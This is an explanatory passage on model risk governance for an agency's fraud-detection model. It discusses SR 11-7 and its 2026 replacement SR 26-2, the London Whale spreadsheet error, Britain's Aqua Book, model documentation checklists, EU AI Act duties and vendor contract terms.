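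An industry stress test estimates the total damage that a major flaw in a widely used model would do across all the organisations that rely on it. It needs a regulator or another trusted body, because firms won't show their exposures to competitors. Sharing near misses takes less work, but people tend to stay silent when they expect someone else to speak up, and a vendor may prefer that its customers not compare notes. The agency could require in its contract that the vendor tell every customer about any serious fault that any one of them reports. If the new address form then doubled the false positives at one agency, the others would hear of it before introducing a similar form.

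These measures should come first. Paying for a second model makes sense only after someone has compared its errors with the first model's on cases where the truth is known. The agency's random investigations provide such cases. They can also expose a flaw shared by all the vendor's customers, because investigators who don't see the model's score reach their findings independently of it.

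## Independent review, documentation and official standards

The people who choose, tune and run the benefits agency's model have reasons to think well of it. The manager has promised savings, the vendor wants the contract renewed, and the analysts would have to redo months of work if the model failed. An independent reviewer checks their work without a stake in the result.

### What the reviewer does

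American bank regulators have described this job in detail. The OCC, which supervises national banks, issued guidance on checking models in 2000. Its *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) extended that guidance to the design, use and management of models. The Federal Reserve issued the same text as *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) in letter SR 11-7, which is what the guidance is usually called. The guidance divides the review into three parts.

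| Part of the review | What the reviewer checks | At the benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual soundness | Whether the design, the variables and the evidence for them make sense | Does the training file record uninvestigated claims as honest? |
| Outcomes analysis | Whether the outputs match what later happened | How many of the frauds in a random sample did the model flag? |
| Ongoing monitoring | Whether the model still works and people still use it as intended | Has another office started using the fraud score to rank housing applications? |

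Reviewers who read only the model builders' report will mostly find the faults the builders chose to mention. Reviewers should rebuild the training file from the raw records, work through a few cases by hand and rerun the main test themselves.

She also needs to know which models exist. In its letter, the Federal Reserve asks banks to keep an inventory of models in use, in development and recently retired. The agency's entry for its fraud model could list the owner, the version, the permitted uses, the data sources, the date of the last test and any known faults. When the address form changes, staff could search the inventory to find every other model that uses addresses. Retired models belong in the inventory because someone may still be running one in a spreadsheet.

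SR 11-7's guiding principle is effective challenge, which means critical review by people who can find a model's limits and get it changed. Such review depends on the reviewers' incentives, competence and influence. A statistician whose bonus rises with the model's savings has little incentive to find fault. An outside auditor who can't follow the code may be impartial but will miss things, and a junior analyst may find a serious error but have her memo ignored.

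A model's users can challenge it too, but the OCC warns that they are less likely to question a result that benefits them. They may conclude that the risk is low because the results look good for the institution. At the agency, managers would probably complain sooner about a model that found too little fraud than about one that accused too many families.

The Federal Reserve judges a review partly by how the organisation responds to the problems found. The agency should therefore record each finding with an owner and a deadline, and have the reviewer confirm that the problem has been fixed, which nobody did at JPMorgan Chase.

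### The London Whale

In 2012 the bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested its surplus deposits, lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies can pay their debts. Other traders had nicknamed one of the office's London staff the London Whale because his positions were so large. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations and the bank each published their own account of the losses in 2013.

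The office measured its risk by value at risk (VaR), the loss it expected to exceed on only one trading day in 20. In January 2012 its VaR went over the limit. At the end of the month it adopted a new model, which the Senate inquiry found cut its VaR overnight from $132 million to $66 million. The office could then add to its positions without appearing to take excessive risk.

According to the bank's inquiry, staff ran the new model by copying and pasting figures between spreadsheets. One formula was meant to divide the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum. If a rate rises from 100 to 110, the correct result is 10/105, or 9.5%, but the spreadsheet would give 10/210, or 4.8%. The inquiry concluded that this probably halved the measured volatility and lowered the VaR.

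The bank's review group had described the manual process as error-prone. It approved the model anyway, with a plan for the office to automate the calculation. Neither the reviewers nor the office's risk staff checked whether that happened. The inquiry also found some evidence that pressure from the office had hurried the review.

Recalculating one row by hand would have exposed the faulty formula. Comparing the model with outcomes could also have revealed a problem. If the true VaR was $132 million and daily results followed a bell curve, losses would exceed $66 million on about one day in five, or about 12 days in 60 trading days, compared with the three expected under the model.

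The faulty model was only one cause of the loss. The Senate inquiry found that the office breached its risk limits more than 330 times in the first four months of 2012, and that traders had hidden losses by overvaluing their positions. An accurate VaR would have given another warning to managers who had already disregarded many. SR 11-7 had been in force for nine months when the bank began using the new model, so good guidance on effective challenge evidently did not guarantee that a bank would practise it.

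### What changed in April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced the 2011 text with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance keeps the three parts of the review and the idea of effective challenge, but is less demanding in several places.

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
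|---|---|---|
| Banks covered | All, in proportion to their size and use of models | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Model risk | Harmful consequences of wrong or misused outputs | Harmful *financial* consequences |
| What counts as a model | Quantitative methods based on theories, techniques and assumptions | Only complex ones, leaving out simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them |
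| Frequency of review | At least once a year | Depends on the model and its use |
| Inventory | Banks should keep one | Described as common practice |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |

A smaller bank may still need the guidance if it relies heavily on complex models. SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards for any bank, and failing to follow it will not by itself lead to supervisory criticism. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) includes this qualification with the word "alone", and a footnote in SR 26-2 has the same effect. Regulators can still act if poor management of models breaks the law or makes a bank unsafe.

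SR 26-2 also says that a reviewer who can't usefully assess the theory behind an opaque model may do better with interpretability measures or by benchmarking the model against others. Both are sensible additions to assessing the theory but weak substitutes for it, since explanations can mislead and models can share errors. Benchmarking is most useful where the models' results differ. The agency's reviewer could have someone investigate 300 claims that the opaque model flags and the old rule doesn't, without showing the investigator either result.

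The narrower definitions matter more outside banking. Michigan's unemployment system made its false accusations by applying rules to mismatched records, and a similar program at a bank might not count as a model under SR 26-2. Wrongly stopping a family's payment harms the family far more than the agency, so a definition based on the operator's financial losses would miss most of the harm. An agency that borrows from the bank guidance should use the 2011 definition of model risk and apply it to any automated rule that can hurt people.

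### The argument over flexibility

The case for SR 26-2 is that reviewers can spend more of their time on the most important models. Suppose a bank has 500 models and 20 reviewers who each work 40 weeks a year. If they review every model equally, each one gets 1.6 weeks. If they spend half a week on each of the 450 least important models, the other 50 get 11.5 weeks each, enough time to rebuild a training file and look for leakage. SR 11-7 also directed banks to concentrate on the most important models, but it still called for a review of every model each year.

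The regulators have made a similar argument about suppliers. The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance* (2026) reports their finding that banks often read the 2023 guidance on outside suppliers as mandatory, and that some then applied heavy oversight to every supplier regardless of risk. The agencies propose to replace that guidance with another text that sets no enforceable standards. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026) gave the public more time to respond.

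Critics fear that banks will use the freedom to do less. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has asked the regulators to withdraw recent policies that limit examiners' powers. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* describes those policies as making it harder for examiners to criticise a bank. Her objection concerns supervision in general and cyberattacks in particular, but it also applies to model reviews. A bank's internal reviewers get part of their influence from outside examiners. When a manager asked why he should delay a profitable model, a reviewer could once answer that the regulator expected it. Now she has to show that the model threatens the bank's safety or breaks the law, which is much harder before anything has gone wrong.

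Letting banks choose their methods seems reasonable. Dropping the yearly minimum is riskier, because a bank will give the least scrutiny to the models it considers unimportant, and it may be wrong about them. SR 26-2 does say that banks should watch for changes that could make a minor model important. The guidance is too recent for anyone to know whether banks have cut their reviews.

### Generative AI and the missing request for information

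SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which takes actions, on the ground that both are new and changing fast, so banks must choose suitable controls for them. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) criticizes the guidance for leaving bankers to sort out many of their concerns alone, and American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* points out that they must still manage the risks. Pape's *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026) reports that state attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the agencies.

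The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied SR 26-2, said the agencies would issue a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". The request would ask the public for evidence, not create rules. In June, when it was still only planned, CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported that examiners were already asking banks about human oversight, suppliers and "kill switches". The agencies had apparently not issued the request by early December 2026. The FDIC did publish a request that mentions AI, but it concerns examinations of banks' computer systems.

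In November the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) announced a framework to help examiners evaluate banks' use of AI, which the US government now calls super intelligence. In the framework, the OCC (2026) tells examiners to look at what a system could do if it failed, not how advanced it is. A simple program that can send payments may be more dangerous than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) adds that a single review may not be enough for a system whose behaviour changes with updates, instructions or a supplier's modifications.

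Banks can use the framework to see what an examiner may ask, though it creates no new requirements and the OCC doesn't expect them to assess themselves against it. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reports that regulators were already asking in October how banks limit, monitor, audit and shut down AI agents. Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners have some of the tools they need. Those tools will work only if examiners can make banks act on their findings.

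### Bank rules in Britain and Canada

Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority took a broader view than the American regulators in its supervisory statement SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024. The statement applies to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate their capital requirements. These banks must make a named senior manager responsible for model risk, rank their models by importance and have independent staff validate them. The regulator also asks them to consider similar controls for complex rule-based methods that materially affect decisions, even if these don't count as models. A British bank with a program like Michigan's would therefore have a reason to review it.

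Canada's revised Guideline E-23 takes effect on 1 May 2027. It applies to banks and other federally regulated financial institutions, such as insurers, and its definition of a model explicitly includes AI and machine-learning methods. Like SS1/23, it covers models from outside suppliers. Both set out principles and leave much of the method to the institution, so a regulator can be flexible about how banks review models without excluding the newest kinds from its guidance.

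### A rail franchise and the Aqua Book

In August 2012 Britain's Department for Transport chose FirstGroup over Virgin to run trains on the West Coast main line. Virgin challenged the decision in court, and in October the government cancelled the competition because officials had made mistakes in assessing the bids. Reimbursing the bidders cost more than £40 million.

The department had to estimate how much money each bidder's owners should promise in case the railway earned less than forecast. Sam Laidlaw's official inquiry found that officials had used a tool designed for another purpose and had mixed up figures that included inflation with figures that did not. At 3% inflation, £100 million in 2010 prices becomes about £156 million after 15 years, so this mistake matters a great deal over a long contract. The department also kept the tool from the bidders, who had a strong reason to look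 for mistakes in it.

The Treasury's permanent secretary, Nicholas Macpherson, then reviewed models across government and found more than 500 that were critical to departments' work. In 2015 the Treasury published the Aqua Book, which gives guidance on producing and checking such analysis. It separates the roles of the commissioner, who needs an answer, the analyst, who produces it, and the assurer, who checks that the analysis is fit for its purpose. All three have to understand the question. The transport department's tool might have been adequate for its original purpose, and a reviewer who checked only its arithmetic could have approved it.

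For the benefits agency, the Aqua Book may be a better starting point than the bank guidance because it treats the quality of a public decision as the goal. A commissioner who requests a fraud score should state what action it will lead to, such as sending a letter or stopping a payment, so that the analyst does not have to guess.

### Checklists for studies and cards for models

Reviewers can't assess undocumented work. Medical researchers have developed two complementary lists for prediction models. TRIPOD+AI, which Gary Collins and colleagues published in 2024, has 27 items that a study should report, such as where the data came from, how the researchers defined the outcome and how they handled missing values. PROBAST+AI, published in 2025, helps readers judge whether the methods were sound. Its questions cover the participants and data, the predictors, the outcome and the analysis, with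 separate questions for building a model and for evaluating it.

A study can satisfy a reporting checklist and still be bad. Researchers who state plainly that they predicted high blood pressure from the use of blood-pressure drugs have reported completely, but their model is still useless. TRIPOD+AI lets readers see the fault, and PROBAST+AI prompts them to count it against the study.

REFORMS, published in 2024, serves a similar purpose for research in any field that uses machine learning. Its 32 questions start with the scientific claim and also cover leakage and whether the results will hold elsewhere. A team can use it while planning a study, when problems are still easy to fix.

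A model card is a short document that states a finished model's intended uses, data, test results for different groups and known limits for people who may use it. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the idea in 2019. The agency's card should say that the model's precision is 18%, that this figure assumes 0.5% of claims are fraudulent, and that a score alone never justifies a penalty. It should also give the date and version of the model behind each result, because the vendor may have changed the model after the test.

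### The European Union's duties

The EU's AI Act turns some of these practices into legal duties for systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that public authorities use to decide whether people are eligible for essential benefits, or to reduce or reclaim those benefits. The agency's fraud model would probably count as high-risk if it were used in the EU and its scores influenced payments.

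| Subject | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Data | The provider must use relevant, sufficiently representative data that are as complete and free of errors as possible for the purpose, and must look for harmful bias |
| Documentation | The provider must write technical documentation before sale, keep it current, build in automatic logs and give customers instructions that state the system's accuracy and limits |
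| Oversight | The provider must design the system so that people can understand its limits, override it and stop it, and the customer must assign trained people with the authority to do so |

Customers must also monitor the system and generally keep its logs for at least six months. The Act requires a design that helps overseers stay aware of automation bias, but awareness alone does little to prevent it.

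The duties for systems used in areas such as benefits, credit and hiring were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

Under the Act, companies that break these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. However, most providers outside biometrics will assess their own compliance before selling a system, so an agency that buys one shouldn't treat the provider's declaration as an independent review.

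### What to demand from a secretive vendor

SR 26-2 says a bank should understand the design of a vendor's model and check its performance, even if the bank never receives the vendor's code, data or methods. An operator in this position can get most of what it needs through the contract if it asks before signing.

The most valuable contract term is the right to test the model. The University of Michigan team needed only its own patients' records and the scores from Epic's first sepsis model, not Epic's code, to discover that the model missed two thirds of cases. The benefits agency could send the vendor its 10,000 randomly investigated claims without the outcomes, receive the scores and calculate the results itself. The contract should let the agency repeat such tests at any time, use an outside expert and share the findings with the vendor's other customers.

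The agency should also ask for the validation data, meaning the records behind the vendor's advertised results. If privacy law forbids sharing them, the agency should ask for a full description instead. The description should cover which organisations and years the records came from, how those organisations defined fraud, which cases the vendor excluded and how the results varied between groups. If the vendor will show these details only to someone bound to secrecy, the agency can appoint a reviewer on those terms, as long as the reviewer may report any fault that affects the agency's decisions.

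A test result is valid only while the model stays the same, so the vendor must give notice of changes. The agency needs enough time to test a new version before it goes live, and the right to keep using the old one until then. It can check for unannounced changes by storing 1,000 old claims and rescoring them every week under new reference numbers. If a change alters 1% of scores at random, the chance of missing it in a given week is about 0.004%. That chance rises to 37% if the change alters only one score in 1,000.

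National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* (2026) suggests further terms for banks, including audit rights, prompt incident reports, limits on using customers' data for training and an agreed division of liability. Liability matters because a vendor that pays nothing for false accusations has little reason to reduce them.

Finally, the agency should have the right to end the contract without penalty if the model fails a stated test, and to take its claims, scores and outcomes with it in a format that another system can read. This right is worth little without a working alternative, which is another reason to keep the old rule running. If the vendor refuses all these terms and the agency can't find another vendor, it should limit the model to decisions where an error would do little harm, such as which claimants receive a letter.

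### Do standards change practice?

Nobody seems to have published a study comparing the losses of banks that followed the SR 11-7 guidance closely with those of banks that didn't. Such a study would be difficult because regulators' findings about individual banks are mostly confidential, and because banks with more dangerous models may also review them more carefully. The London Whale case shows that review can fail, but models that reviewers stopped are rarely reported.

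Medicine has better evidence, and much of it is discouraging. Pauline Heus and colleagues (2018) found that 146 articles on prediction models, all published before the original TRIPOD checklist of 2015, typically reported 44% of its items. Constanza Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2022) found that 152 machine-learning studies from 2018 and 2019 typically reported 39%. The two sets of studies used different methods, so the comparison doesn't show that reporting got worse, but publishing the checklist hadn't solved the problem. A smaller comparison of articles in leading journals before and after the checklist came out found no clear overall improvement.

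Checklists may work better when journals insist on them. Lucy Turner and colleagues (2012) combined 50 evaluations of CONSORT, the equivalent checklist for randomised trials. Journals that endorsed it published more complete reports on 25 of 27 measures, though the difference was statistically clear on only five. Better journals may be more likely to endorse checklists, so endorsement may not explain the whole difference.

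Developers fill in model cards selectively. Weixin Liang and colleagues (2024) analysed 32,111 cards on Hugging Face, a website where people share models, and found that fewer than half of the models had a card. Developers completed the training section far more often than the sections on limitations and evaluation, which matter most to someone deciding whether to rely on the model.

Even a legal duty may have little visible effect. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish an independent bias audit. Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024) searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audits. The law lets employers decide whether their tools fall under it, so outsiders can't tell how many of the other 373 were breaking it. Requiring employers to publish something about every model, including the reason for any exemption, would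 avoid this problem.

Nobody can yet measure compliance with the EU's high-risk duties, because they don't apply until December 2027. There also seems to be no controlled study of whether vendor contracts like the one above lead to fewer wrong decisions.

An organisation can still test its own reviewers, much as it tests its caseworkers. The benefits agency could give them a copy of its model with planted faults, such as a "payment suspended" variable, duplicate claims in the test set and a formula that divides by the wrong number. Reviewers who miss most of the faults need more time or training. If they find the faults but managers still approve the model, the reviewers lack influence.
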